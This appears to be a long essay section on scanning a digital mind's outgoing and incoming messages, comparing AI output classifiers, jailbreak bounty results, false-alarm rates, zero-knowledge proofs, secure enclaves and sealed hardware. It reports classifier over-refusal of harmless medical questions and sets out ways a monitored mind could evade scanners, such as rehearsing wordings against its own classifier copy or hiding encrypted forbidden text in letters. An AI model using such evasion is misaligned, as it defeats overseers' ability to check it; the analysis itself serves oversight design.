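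A boundary scanner might still reveal some of a digital mind's thoughts indirectly. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an AI could build an accurate model of someone's inner thoughts and personality from their public behaviour, and that building the model could perhaps itself violate their privacy. An overseer who kept every message a mind had sent might be able to build such a model too. A boundary scanner therefore protects a mind's thoughts much better if it deletes whatever it does not flag.

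### Harm that never leaves

We can leave people's thoughts alone partly because a thought harms no one else until the thinker acts on it. That might not be true of a digital mind. Bostrom and Shulman describe "mind crime", in which an AI creates conscious beings inside its own mind and abuses them. A boundary scanner would not detect this, because the victims could suffer for years while the AI exchanged friendly messages with the outside world.

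The host might get a clue from how much of the hardware a mind uses. Bostrom and Shulman think that significant consciousness requires significant computation, so a mind running others inside itself would probably use more. But heavy use could just as well mean that the mind was working on a difficult problem.

A host could also harm the mind itself without sending it a message. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) surveys the moral problems of copying the function of nervous systems into software. Gizmodo reports Sandberg's concern that emulations could lack privacy and that someone could copy, edit or instantly erase them. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says it is better to assume that emulated people have feelings and deserve rights, even if we doubt it.

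Encryption would protect a digital mind from some of what worries Sandberg, because a host that cannot read the mind's memories cannot choose which one to change. But the host could still delete the mind, and a scanner that checks only inputs and outputs would not detect the deletion. The mind could complain to an overseer only if the host left the connection open.

For these reasons Bostrom and Shulman want society to be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of running digital minds, including privately owned computers. They suggest something like child protective services. A digital inspector would get full access to a computer, report whether it found criminal activity, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public, so that anyone could check how it worked.

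Such an inspector would read every thought but release only a short answer, whereas a boundary scanner reads no thoughts that stay inside but may pass whole messages to a reviewer. The inspector could find victims of mind crime, which is a large advantage. Whether the inspection violates privacy depends on whether it is an intrusion to read something and keep nothing, a question that also divides Europe's lawyers. Farahany says it is rarely, if ever, permissible to intrude on freedom of thought, so she would probably object even to an inspector that keeps nothing.

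The proposal has two other problems. An inspector cannot read an encrypted mind without a key, and Bostrom and Shulman themselves note that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. The inspector is also an AI, and it might have interests. Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should use an AI capable of informed consent for work it has not agreed to, and the inspector's work would include losing its memories after every inspection.

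### What a mind may read

A boundary scanner could check inputs as well as outputs. On a phone, this means checking what other people send, but the owner can still learn about the world in other ways, such as by reading a newspaper. A digital mind would learn about the world only through its inputs, including books, conversations and any camera it used to see. Blocking some of these inputs would limit what the mind could read and therefore think about, while reporting matches to an overseer would reveal part of what it read.

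The mind would also retrieve its own notes through this scanner. Suppose it saves a note in January, and in March a curator adds an entry to the list that happens to match the note. When the mind looks for the note in April, the scanner withholds it. If the mind relied on its notes as Otto does, it would lose something it had believed for three months, and it might not realize that anything was missing.

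Inputs are still worth checking, because a scanner could protect a digital mind from manipulation. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that humans may need guardian AIs to protect them from extremely persuasive ones, and a digital mind might need similar help. Farahany told Nautilus that the law should recognise a right against the manipulation of thought. But whoever controlled the scanner's list of blocked content could also manipulate the mind by keeping information from it.

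The safest version would warn the mind and let it decide, much as Levy and Robinson's grooming detector leaves the decision to the potential victim. The warning would have to come before the mind read the message, because a message designed to corrupt a mind might work as soon as it was read.

### No way to opt out

An iPhone owner could have avoided Apple's scanner by turning off iCloud Photos, but a digital mind would have to stop communicating altogether to avoid being scanned. Even under Belgium's "upload moderation" proposal, people who refused scanning could still have sent text.

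If the mind refused, it might lose its servers as well as contact with others. In the example, it rents those servers and presumably pays for them by working. If it stopped sending anything out, it would stop earning, and the host could switch it off.

Moving to another host would be difficult too. The mind would have to send all of itself, including every memory, across the boundary, and a scanner that checked this transfer would read everything the encryption was meant to hide. Bostrom and Shulman think that moving from one computer to another can satisfy a mind's interest in survival, so a mind might have good reason to leave a bad host. An overseer could exempt such moves from scanning, but the mind could then take any prohibited material it had stored with it. The exemption would also help little if every host required a scanner.

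A mind that depends on its host to keep running is in a poor position to negotiate, though the host might reply that the mind accepted the scanner when it rented the servers. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent does not reliably protect an AI's interests, especially if someone has engineered the AI to consent. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, expects conscious emulations to be vulnerable and thinks other writers have given this less attention than other ethical problems.

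The best defense of boundary scanning is that the mind could be worse off without it. If overseers won't allow encrypted minds unless they can check something, the alternative is to run the mind in plaintext, where its host can read everything. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society may need to watch very closely, for a time, misaligned AIs whose goals conflict with those of humans. They suggest that such AIs may be owed compensation for the restrictions, perhaps after the danger has passed.

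## Could a scanner recognise harm in what a mind says?

A scanner at the boundary of a digital mind would have to tell harmful messages from harmless ones. Matching against a list of known items, the most reliable part of client-side scanning, would seldom help. If a mind explained to someone how to make a nerve agent, it would probably write a new explanation that was not on any list, so the scanner would have to judge what the text meant.

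A scanner with a list of known harmful content could still catch a mind forwarding a known abuse image or a copy of known malicious software, as reliably as it would on a phone. But an overseer would worry more about things only a capable mind can do, such as designing a new virus or finding an unknown flaw in a bank's software, which no list covers.

Looser matching, which helps a scanner catch edited copies of a photo, would not solve the problem. Two sets of instructions can describe the same procedure without sharing a sentence, and changing a single number can make dangerous instructions useless.

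### The classifiers AI companies use

AI companies have a similar difficulty, because a chatbot writes new text in every reply. Several run classifiers on their models' inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early system from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. The system was meant to stop people from using Claude to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

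The developers wrote a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. One version allowed explanations of high-school chemistry but not advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then generated examples of allowed and blocked content, and the developers trained two classifiers on them. One classifier checked the user's request, and the other checked Claude's reply as Claude wrote it. After each word or part of a word, the second classifier estimated how likely the whole reply was to be harmful, and it cut the reply off if the estimate rose too high.

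To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards on most questions in a subject. It set ten questions about weapons and offered up to $15,000. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had obtained answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

The prototype that people had spent 3,000 hours attacking refused far too many harmless requests, so the team trained a more practical version. In an automated test, the new version blocked over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for Claude alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing power.

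The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026), describes a system with two stages. The first is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity while it writes. The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a second classifier, which reads the request and the reply together because a reply that looks harmless can mean something else in light of the request. The system combines both scores to decide whether to refuse.

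| | 2025 version | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Requests and replies, separately | Internal activity, then request and reply together |
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than before | 0.05% of queries |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Testing by people | Over 3,000 hours, on a prototype | About 1,700 hours |

The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system ran alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human testers made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness, but no universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions.

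Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries and as an 87% drop from 2025. Cunningham and colleagues count every refused query in that figure, including any that deserved refusal, so the rate of wrong refusals may be slightly lower. But the improvement was smaller than the 87% suggests. In their own comparison, a system of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, and the new one refuses about a third less than that.

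### What the probe reads

The new system needs little compute because of the probe, but the probe would be a poor model for a boundary scanner because it works on what happens inside Claude before a reply is complete. The equivalent in a digital mind would be a device that reads thoughts, which would bring back much of the privacy conflict that scanning only at the boundary was meant to avoid.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested two classifiers in sequence without a probe, which is closer to what a boundary scanner could do. That system refused only 0.036% of real traffic. It needed about eight times as much computing as the version with the probe, which suggests an overhead of perhaps 8% instead of 1%. Testers found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. This was a higher rate than with the probe, where they found one, but the counts are too small to compare with confidence. Experts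 working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version without the probe, though only with substantial effort and automated tools. A scanner that did not read the mind's thoughts would therefore need more computing and might be somewhat easier to defeat, but it would not necessarily make more false accusations.

Other companies have made different choices. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI hardware that summarises current practice, Google DeepMind uses probes on its Gemini models to detect help with cyberattacks. OpenAI described a system for GPT-5 in which a fast classifier identifies biological topics and a reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the answer. The system scans users' messages, final answers and the model's calls to other software. A digital mind would act on the world through such calls as well as through letters, so its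 overseer would probably want to check both.

All of these systems guard mainly against users who want to misuse a model. With a digital mind, the suspected sender might be the mind itself, and tests on chatbots with human users don't show how well a classifier would perform in that case.

### False alarms on the most capable models

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for a broader range of forbidden subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival one. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions. A session can contain many queries, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% from January.

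An average false-alarm rate also hides how much the rate varies between kinds of question. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Fable 5 on standard medical questions in the weeks after its release. It refused 17.4% of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. On a test of rare-disease diagnosis, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, many of them inherited metabolic disorders in children, while two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused none. The pattern suggests that a classifier caused the refusals, although the researchers could not inspect the system to confirm this.

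Anthropic had expected something like this. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution with expert advice and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that programmers using Claude Code would see about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic still kept a wide safety margin in that release, accepting that it would block some harmless work. The current model, Fable 5.2, also has strong safeguards in both fields, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

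These companies have made false alarms much rarer within a few months, and more progress is likely. But the June classifier would often have flagged harmless messages from a digital mind that specialised in children's metabolic diseases. A chatbot user whose request is wrongly flagged can still take the weaker model's answer, but if an overseer replaced a mind's letter with one by a less capable mind, the letter would no longer be from the same person.

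### No guarantee from outside

Better training may not remove every failure. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain standard cryptographic assumptions, there can be models for which no efficient external filter can reliably tell harmful prompts or outputs from harmless ones.

The paper illustrates the problem with a brain in a vat between two filters, one on its inputs and one on its outputs. The arrangement proposed for a digital mind is very similar, so the result bears directly on any promise that a scanner at the boundary would catch everything.

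The proof shows that such models can exist, not that filters are useless in ordinary cases. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but respond that in cryptography, weaknesses that looked artificial have later led to real attacks. That is a good reason not to rely on a filter alone, but it gives no estimate of how often a filter would fail on a given mind. Anthropic's tests are better evidence of that.

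### When one message is enough

Apple could wait for about 30 matches before anyone looked, because it was searching for collections. A single message containing a workable weapon design could lead to thousands of deaths, so a scanner looking for such messages must act on the first one. The overseer then loses most of the protection against false alarms that Apple's threshold provided.

In the earlier example, a photo library with 0.1 false matches on average had about a 3 × 10⁻⁶³ chance of a false alarm at a threshold of 30 matches. With the same scanner and photos, a threshold of one match raises that chance to 1 − e⁻⁰·¹, or about 10%.

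A classifier has a much higher error rate. Suppose a fast digital mind sends 10,000 harmless messages a day and the scanner wrongly flags 0.05% of them, the share of queries that Anthropic's January system refused. The mind would get an average of five false flags a day. The table shows its chance of reaching various flag thresholds on a given day, assuming that errors are independent and the count resets every night.

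| Threshold | Harmful messages that could pass first | Chance of a false alarm that day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 9 | 3.2% |
| 20 | 19 | About 1 in 3 million |
| 30 | 29 | About 1 in 35 trillion |

With a threshold of 30 flags a day, even this classifier would very rarely raise a false alarm about an innocent mind, but a guilty one could send 29 weapon designs a day without being caught. With a threshold of one, an innocent mind would set off an alarm almost every day.

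To limit the mind to one false alarm a year, the scanner would need a false positive rate of about one in 3.7 million, about 1,800 times lower than 0.05%. To match Apple's promise of less than one chance in a trillion per year, it would need a rate of about one in 4 × 10¹⁸. No test set is large enough to verify such a rate. If one message in a million were dangerous, a scanner with a 0.05% rate would produce about 500 false flags for every real one.

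The scanner's errors would not be independent either. Fable 5's refusals clustered on particular subjects, so a mind that wrote about metabolic disease all day might pass a threshold of 30 flags within a few hours, while one that wrote poetry might never be flagged.

An overseer could partly replace the threshold with further checks on the same message, as Anthropic's second stage does. The probe flags 5.5% of traffic and the system refuses 0.05%, so the second stage clears about 99% of what the probe flags. But a second check on one message protects less against false alarms than requiring a second flagged message. Two classifiers tend to be misled by the same things, such as a harmless question about a dangerous disease. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of a probe and an ordinary classifier were more independent than those of two ordinary classifiers, but a boundary scanner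 could not use the probe.

Thresholds would still suit harms that build up over many messages, such as spam, fraud or a collection of abuse images. An overseer could require 30 matches for these harms and only one for weapons. Most false alarms would then be about weapons, where an accusation is most serious.

### How much must the scanner understand?

Judging a message about a dangerous subject requires considerable knowledge of that subject. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating toxic parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. A crude scanner would block both kinds of work, and a better one would need to take into account why someone was doing it.

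A scanner might also need to know what the mind had read. Anthropic switched from checking requests and replies separately to checking them together because this seemed to work better. Testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts on the combined design, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older one. At the older rate they would have found about four, so some of the improvement may be luck, but the reasoning behind the change is sound. For a chatbot, the context is usually one conversation. The meaning of a digital mind's letter might depend on a book the mind read last spring or on ten years of friendship with the recipient. To read the letter in context, a scanner would have to keep a long record of what the mind had read and written.

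When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It logs every time an employee looks at the data. If a digital mind's traffic were kept in the same way, the record would contain everything it had said to anyone in the past month.

The scanner would therefore be a powerful tool for reading private content. Unlike a perceptual hash, a classifier has to interpret everything it checks, including love letters and complaints about the host. It may output only "harmful" or "harmless", but whoever controlled it could make it look for something else. Sharma and colleagues count it as an advantage that developers can adapt their classifiers to new threats by changing the constitution and retraining. A government could use the same procedure to search for dissent, without having to get a poisoned picture past a curator.

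Written rules have one advantage over a list of fingerprints, because an overseer could publish them and the mind could then read what it was forbidden to send and object. But the rules only guide the training, and the trained classifier may not follow them. For example, it may block a diagnosis of phenylketonuria in a child, though it's unlikely that anyone at Anthropic wrote a rule against that.

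It is less clear how capable the scanner must be compared with the mind. Anthropic's second-stage classifier is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than the Sonnet 4.5 it guards, so a scanner can be useful even if it is less capable than the mind. Ball and colleagues point out that someone would also have to make sure a filter as powerful as the model was safe. They add that its owner could then use the filter instead of the untrusted model. This makes sense for a tool, but a scanner can't replace a digital mind whose own life matters. A scanner capable enough to follow everything the mind wrote might also have interests of its own, as Bostrom and Shulman's digital inspector might.

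A company can reduce the intrusion by changing who holds the data. Anthropic has designed a system for businesses in which the customer stores the traffic on its own cloud and, by default, does any human review itself. A digital mind could similarly choose a trusted advocate to hold its records and review flagged messages first. But the overseer would have to trust the advocate, and a mind planning something terrible would choose a sympathetic one.

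### A scanner for a few grave subjects

The best reply to the worry about a powerful reader is to limit what the scanner can detect. It could flag only help with weapons of mass destruction, for instance, and ignore politics, gossip and petty crime. It could then be small and specialised, with little ability to interpret anything else it processed.

Some evidence suggests that a scanner could recognise harmful content. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes a classifier that covers only toxin design. Its developers took a language model trained on biomedical papers and trained it further on 300 requests for toxin designs and 300 harmless requests about proteins. When the classifier screened requests to 32 models, it cut the paper's measure of biosecurity risk to 0.5% or less. However, the harmless training examples all concerned protein design, so the rate of false alarms might be different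 for ordinary letters.

A specialised check can outperform a general one. *BioFirewall* (2026) compares a dedicated check for hazardous genetic sequences with general language models. The dedicated check caught 63% of the hazardous sequences with no more than one false alarm among 100 harmless ones. When the developers accepted a false positive rate of 12%, it caught all the hazardous sequences, while DeepSeek, a general model, caught 54% at the same rate. But 100 harmless sequences are far too few to establish the very low error rates that a threshold of one requires, and a 12% rate would be much too high for everyday traffic.

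A small filter also has to be trained for the right subject. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, a 2026 study of biology assistants, tested a compact IBM classifier for toxic language on answers about biology. The classifier could not separate the study's matched levels of biological content. More than half of the texts were too long for it and were cut short, which may explain part of the failure.

The reply weakens as minds become more capable. Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but in June 2026 it wrote that it was no longer certain this was enough. It was concerned about well-resourced attackers, and its models had become better at real scientific work. One had outperformed specialised software at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Even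 after the August update, Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

A narrow scanner is a reasonable compromise for a mind of modest scientific ability, but for one that can do original biology, it may have to forbid much of the work of an ordinary research career. Anthropic vets human scientists and gives those it approves a version of its model with looser safeguards. An overseer could license digital minds in the same way, using a less sensitive scanner for a mind with a recognised reason to discuss viruses.

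## Could a mind prove it was scanned without being read?

Whoever controls the scanner of a digital mind can defeat the scan's purpose. If the mind controls it, the mind can switch it off, or show it a harmless letter and send a different one. If the host or the overseer controls it, they can change the program so that it copies every message. Phones have a similar problem, since an offender can install a doctored app and a phone maker can extend a scanner with an update, but it is milder because a phone's owner can buy another phone.

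One solution would be a scanner that neither side can alter without the other noticing. The mind could attach a mathematical proof to each message showing that it was scanned, or both sides could rely on a program or device that the host cannot tamper with. The designs below all come from work on networks, cloud services and AI chips, not on digital minds.

### Proving that a message follows a rule

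*Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes*, by Grubbs, Arun and colleagues, uses zero-knowledge proofs to let a network enforce rules on traffic it cannot read. A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that a statement is true. A middlebox is a device that inspects traffic passing through a network, such as the filter that American schools must use to block adult websites. The filter reads the addresses that pupils' laptops look up, so it stops working when the laptops encrypt those lookups.

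In the proposed system, a laptop downloads the list of blocked sites when it joins the network. It then opens an ordinary encrypted connection to the outside server that looks up addresses. Before each lookup, it checks the address against the list. If the address is allowed, the laptop encrypts the request and creates a proof that the address inside is not on the list. The middlebox checks the proof and forwards the request without learning the address. If the address is on the list, no valid proof exists, so the laptop shows an error and sends nothing.

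The hard part is stopping the sender from encrypting one message and proving something about another. Suppose a message is a number, and the sender encrypts it by adding a secret key. The sender adds the key 4 to the forbidden message 5 and sends 9. If nobody can check the key, the sender can claim it was 7 and prove, with correct arithmetic, that 9 − 7 = 2 is an allowed message. The encryption in TLS 1.3, the web's standard, does not rule this out. But two computers opening a connection first exchange messages to agree on a key, and the middlebox can see those messages. Grubbs and colleagues showed that this exchange and the encrypted message together fit only one plaintext. The proof therefore also has to show that the sender used the agreed key.

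With a list of two million blocked sites, a proof took 3.1 or 6.8 seconds per lookup, depending on the protocol. Proving compliance with a firewall rule that allowed only web traffic took 21 seconds per connection. Checking a proof took less than 5 milliseconds. *Zombie*, a later system from an overlapping team (Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues), cut the delay for a lookup to about 250 milliseconds. Part of the encryption doesn't depend on the message, so the laptop can prove that part while idle. Zombie also handles rules about patterns in text, such as bank account numbers, but proving a 2,000-byte message (roughly 350 words) took 6.4 seconds and about 10 gigabytes of memory.

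A mind using this method would not have to trust the overseer with its messages, though the overseer would still see when the mind wrote, how much and usually to whom. The overseer could rely on the proofs only if the mathematics was sound and, in the 2022 version, whoever generated the system's starting parameters was honest, because a dishonest generator could forge proofs.

This is a blocking scanner, like the IWF's upload prevention, so a false positive would stop a letter but lead to no accusation against the mind. Zombie has a faster mode that sends messages immediately and the proofs later. In that mode, a missing proof would itself count against the mind, and any weapon design in the letter would already have been sent.

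The method also has an obvious workaround. A mind could encrypt a forbidden text itself, paste the result into a letter, and truthfully prove that the letter contained no forbidden phrase. Grubbs and colleagues accept this because they think trying to stop all circumvention would turn filtering into censorship. That is sensible for a school network, but an overseer worried about nerve agents would want much stronger protection against circumvention.

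### Proving what a classifier decided

Checking messages against a list or a text pattern would miss most of what an overseer fears, so the mind would have to prove that a classifier had judged its message harmless. Until recently, such proofs were too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers set during training).

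Such proofs now take much less computation. In November 2026, Anthropic and several universities released FlashProve, which proves that a particular language model produced a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users currently cannot tell whether a company has substituted a cheaper model for the one it advertises. The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a rival system that proves a model's whole reply.

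| System | Model size | Text covered | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cited in *DiFR* | 7 billion parameters | 1 token | 2,646 seconds |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | About 0.8 billion | 16 tokens | 526 seconds, without a graphics processor |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are active for each token | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | About 220 seconds on one graphics processor |

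The time per token in the third row works out to less than 1/100,000 of that in the first, for a model over four times as large, though on different hardware and without zero knowledge. The second row comes from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), which tested GPT-2, an old and small language model. The proving method and the hardware evidently matter more than model size.

FlashProve's model, with about 17 billion active parameters, would probably be large enough to scan a mind for many purposes. Anthropic has not published the size of the Haiku model behind its second-stage classifier, but a scanner for one narrow subject could be much smaller than that model. By default, FlashProve proves only the one token that follows a text. This is a drawback for checking long replies, but it suits a classifier that answers "harmful" or "harmless".

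*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a speed of about 110 tokens per second. At that speed, one graphics processor could prove verdicts on about 9,300 texts a day, each 1,024 tokens long. This would almost keep up with the fast mind in the earlier example, which sent 10,000 messages a day. Checking a proof takes about 21 seconds on one processor thread, so three threads could check them all. The proofs would total about 190 gigabytes a day. Each message would also wait nearly four minutes for its batch, which is too slow for conversation but acceptable for letters.

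The electricity and hardware would cost more than these figures suggest. Pogorelec puts FlashProve's overhead at 72 to 94 times the computing needed to run the model normally. Scanning a chatbot without reading its internal activity might add about 8% to the computing it needs. If the mind had to prove every verdict, that 8% would grow to nearly six times the computing it used to think, and with a fixed computing budget it would run at about a seventh of its normal speed. A mind that thought a lot and wrote little would slow down less.

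These systems would also need changes before they could protect a mind. FlashProve hides the model's parameters from a user who already knows the text. A mind would need a proof that hides the text from an overseer who might well know the model. Zero-knowledge proofs can hide either in principle, but FlashProve's published speeds are for proofs that hide the parameters. Sable's proofs hide neither, because they reveal some of the model's intermediate values.

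A proof also covers only a simplified version of the classifier, because both systems replace a model's ordinary arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. In tests on ordinary text, Solberg found that Sable's version of one model chose a different next token from the original 13.7% of the time. Solberg also reports differences of 6.8% and 9.4% for FlashProve. A classifier's one-word verdicts might change less often, but someone would have to measure its false positive rate again on the version used in the proof.

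More seriously, the mind would need its own copy of the classifier to produce the proof. It could then try thousands of wordings of a weapon recipe in private and send the first one that passed, and the overseer would receive a valid proof.

Hiding the rule from the sender would prevent such rehearsals, but this has so far been practical only for simple rules. Grubbs and colleagues outlined but did not build a version of their system with a secret list. *SEEK* (Ghosh and Maniatakos, 2026) lets an investigator search encrypted messages for a secret keyword. The investigator learns only whether the word occurs, and the company storing the messages learns neither the word nor the answer. Searching a week's messages took 1.92 seconds. The system assumes that senders follow the protocol, and it cannot recognise code words. A mind searched in this way would also not know whether the overseer was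 looking for nerve agents or for complaints about the host. Each search reveals very little, but an overseer who could run thousands might learn a lot about the mind's life.

### A scanner inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a part of a processor designed to hide its contents from the machine's owner. The processor can provide attestation, a signed statement about which program it is running. To do this, it computes a fingerprint of the program and signs that fingerprint with a key the manufacturer built in.

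The overseer of a digital mind and someone acting for the mind would first agree on a scanner and publish its code. Inside the enclave, the scanner would check each message from the mind, encrypt it and release it. If the host replaced the scanner with one that copied everything, its code's fingerprint would change. If the mind tried to switch the scanner off, its messages would lack the enclave's signature and the overseer could block them.

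Companies already use this technology to prevent themselves from seeing customers' data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts a request so that only servers running publicly logged software can read it, and those servers discard the data after replying. In June 2025 Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs described a similar approach, confidential inference, which is meant to protect both users' data and the model.

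Neither was designed to search for wrongdoing. Apple's account of Private Cloud Compute focuses on keeping requests hidden from Apple's own staff, and the privacy design doesn't include scanning them for crimes. But the text is readable only inside the protected hardware, so any classifier that needed to read it would have to run there. A scanner for a mind would also run inside the protected hardware.

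The enclave has two large advantages over a proof. It runs the classifier once, with close to the normal amount of computation, instead of 72 times or more. It can also keep the classifier's parameters secret from the mind, so the mind can't rehearse against them. The mind could not then inspect the classifier, but it could inspect the program around it and confirm that only one word, "harmful" or "harmless", left the enclave for each message.

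In return, everyone has to trust the manufacturer, whose key makes the attestation believable. They also have to trust the hardware to resist tampering by the host, who keeps it in his own building. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the guarantee for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. *Zombie* acknowledges that enclaves perform well but avoids them because researchers have broken so many.

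Attestation is also harder for a digital mind than for an iPhone, which checks a distant server before sending it anything. The mind would be checking the machine it runs on, and a host using ordinary hardware could edit the mind's memory to make it believe the check had succeeded. Someone outside would therefore have to hold the key to the encrypted mind and release it only to hardware with a valid attestation. That person could also prevent the mind from running by refusing to release the key.

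Most ways of running an encrypted mind at reasonable speed would probably rely on hardware enclaves. If so, a zero-knowledge proof would mean the overseer didn't have to trust the hardware, but the mind would still depend on the hardware for privacy from the host.

### A sealed processor at the edge of the chip

In 2025, Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple proposed a more physical solution, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). It is meant to let governments and companies verify promises about AI development, such as a limit on the computing used to train a model, without seeing one another's secrets. A "guarantee processor" would sit beside an AI accelerator, the kind of chip that runs large models, and inspect what enters and leaves it. A tamper-resistant enclosure would surround both. The designs would be open for inspection, and authorised parties could update the rules.

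The guarantee processor, if used for a digital mind, would be a boundary scanner in hardware. It would hold the keys, check each outgoing message and then encrypt it. The mind could not bypass it, because the accelerator would have no other connection to the outside. The host could not open it without breaking the seal. This design answers the dilemma more directly than an ordinary enclave does, because the processor's designers treat the machine's owner as a likely attacker.

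However, the edge of a chip is often the wrong boundary for scanning. A large mind would run on many accelerators at once, so a guarantee processor on each chip would handle the mind's thoughts as well as its messages to others, just as a scanner between two data centres would. The sealed processors could instead pass internal traffic to one another encrypted and unscanned, and scan only what left the whole group. They would then need a reliable list of the mind's chips, because a host that could add its own chip to the list could read the mind's thoughts.

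The guarantee processor would also have to be powerful enough to run the check. Comparing fingerprints takes little computing power, but a classifier as large as those AI companies use would need its own accelerator inside the sealed enclosure. An enclave can use chips that are already on sale, but flexHEG is still a proposal, so nobody knows what it would cost at scale or how well its enclosures would resist an attacker with years to work on them.

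### The gap between check and use

Even an unaltered scanner can approve one thing while the recipient gets another. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. For example, a company's filter inspects a link in an email and finds a harmless page. Before the employee clicks, an attacker replaces the page with ransomware, a program that locks files until the victim pays. The filter's approval can also become outdated if the page stays the same but somebody discovers after the check that it is malicious.

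*Half-Moon Cookie* (Zhang, Chakraborti and Reiter, 2026) uses a slow check by the sender and a fast one by the recipient. The sender first compares a file with a blocklist held on a server, without the server seeing the file or the sender seeing the list. If the file is not similar to anything on the list, the server stores a token, a short code that fits only that file but does not reveal its contents. When the recipient gets the file, she asks the server whether it holds a valid token for the file, again without showing it the file. If the sender has swapped the file, no token will fit.

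With tokens, the server can withdraw its approval at any time before the recipient opens the file. Having the server sign each approved file would be simpler, but a signature stays valid even if the server adds the file to the blocklist an hour later, so the recipient would still have to contact the server.

Most of the work is in making sure that the sender fingerprints the real file. For an average email attachment, doing this as one large private computation would take 231 times as long as the method in *Half-Moon Cookie* and send more than 43,000 times as much data.

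This arrangement would suit a digital mind's inputs. Strangers who wanted to write to the mind would do the slow check, and the mind would do the fast one just before reading, so it could avoid a message designed to corrupt it. The blocklist would catch only messages similar to known attacks.

A second check by the recipient would not work for outputs, because it relies on the recipient wanting to know whether the file passed. A friend who had asked the mind for a weapon design would skip it. For outgoing messages, the system has to ensure that the scanned text is the text being sent before anything leaves. A zero-knowledge proof does this by referring to the encrypted message itself. An enclave does it only if the scanner also encrypts the message. If the scanner only returned an approval and the mind did the encrypting, the mind could swap the text in between. A guarantee processor would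 inspect messages at the last point before they left, so the mind could not change them afterward.

### What each design guarantees

In 2020 Andrew Trask and colleagues proposed structured transparency, a framework for describing who can learn what from a flow of information. It separates five properties that people often conflate when arguing about privacy. Input privacy means someone can use information without seeing it. Output privacy means nobody can work out the information from the result. Input verification means the information is genuine, and output verification means the computation was done correctly. Flow governance concerns who can change the rules. The table applies these five properties to a mind's outgoing messages.

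| | Zero-knowledge proof | Scanner in an enclave | Sealed guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy: is the message hidden from the overseer? | Yes, by mathematics | Yes, if the chip is secure | Yes, if the seal holds |
| Output privacy: how much does the result reveal? | Only that the message passed | Whatever the program releases | Whatever the program releases |
| Input verification: did the scanner check the real message? | Yes, if the proof covers the encrypted message | Yes, if the scanner does the encrypting | Yes, if there is no other way out |
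| Output verification: did the agreed rule run correctly? | Yes, by mathematics | Yes, if the attestation is honest | Yes, if the device is honest |
| Flow governance: who can change the rule? | Whoever decides which proofs to accept | Whoever approves the software | Whoever can sign updates |

The zero-knowledge proof gives the strongest guarantees in the first four rows, but it requires by far the most computation and lets the mind study the rule. The enclave is the most practical option for a scanner that has to understand language. An overseer could combine them, using proofs that need little computation for a published list of forbidden items and an enclave for the classifier.

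Output privacy deserves more attention than it usually gets, because how much a verdict reveals depends on the rule. A one-word verdict on a letter reveals almost nothing if the rule concerns nerve agents, but it reveals what the mind most wanted to hide if the rule concerns criticism of the host.

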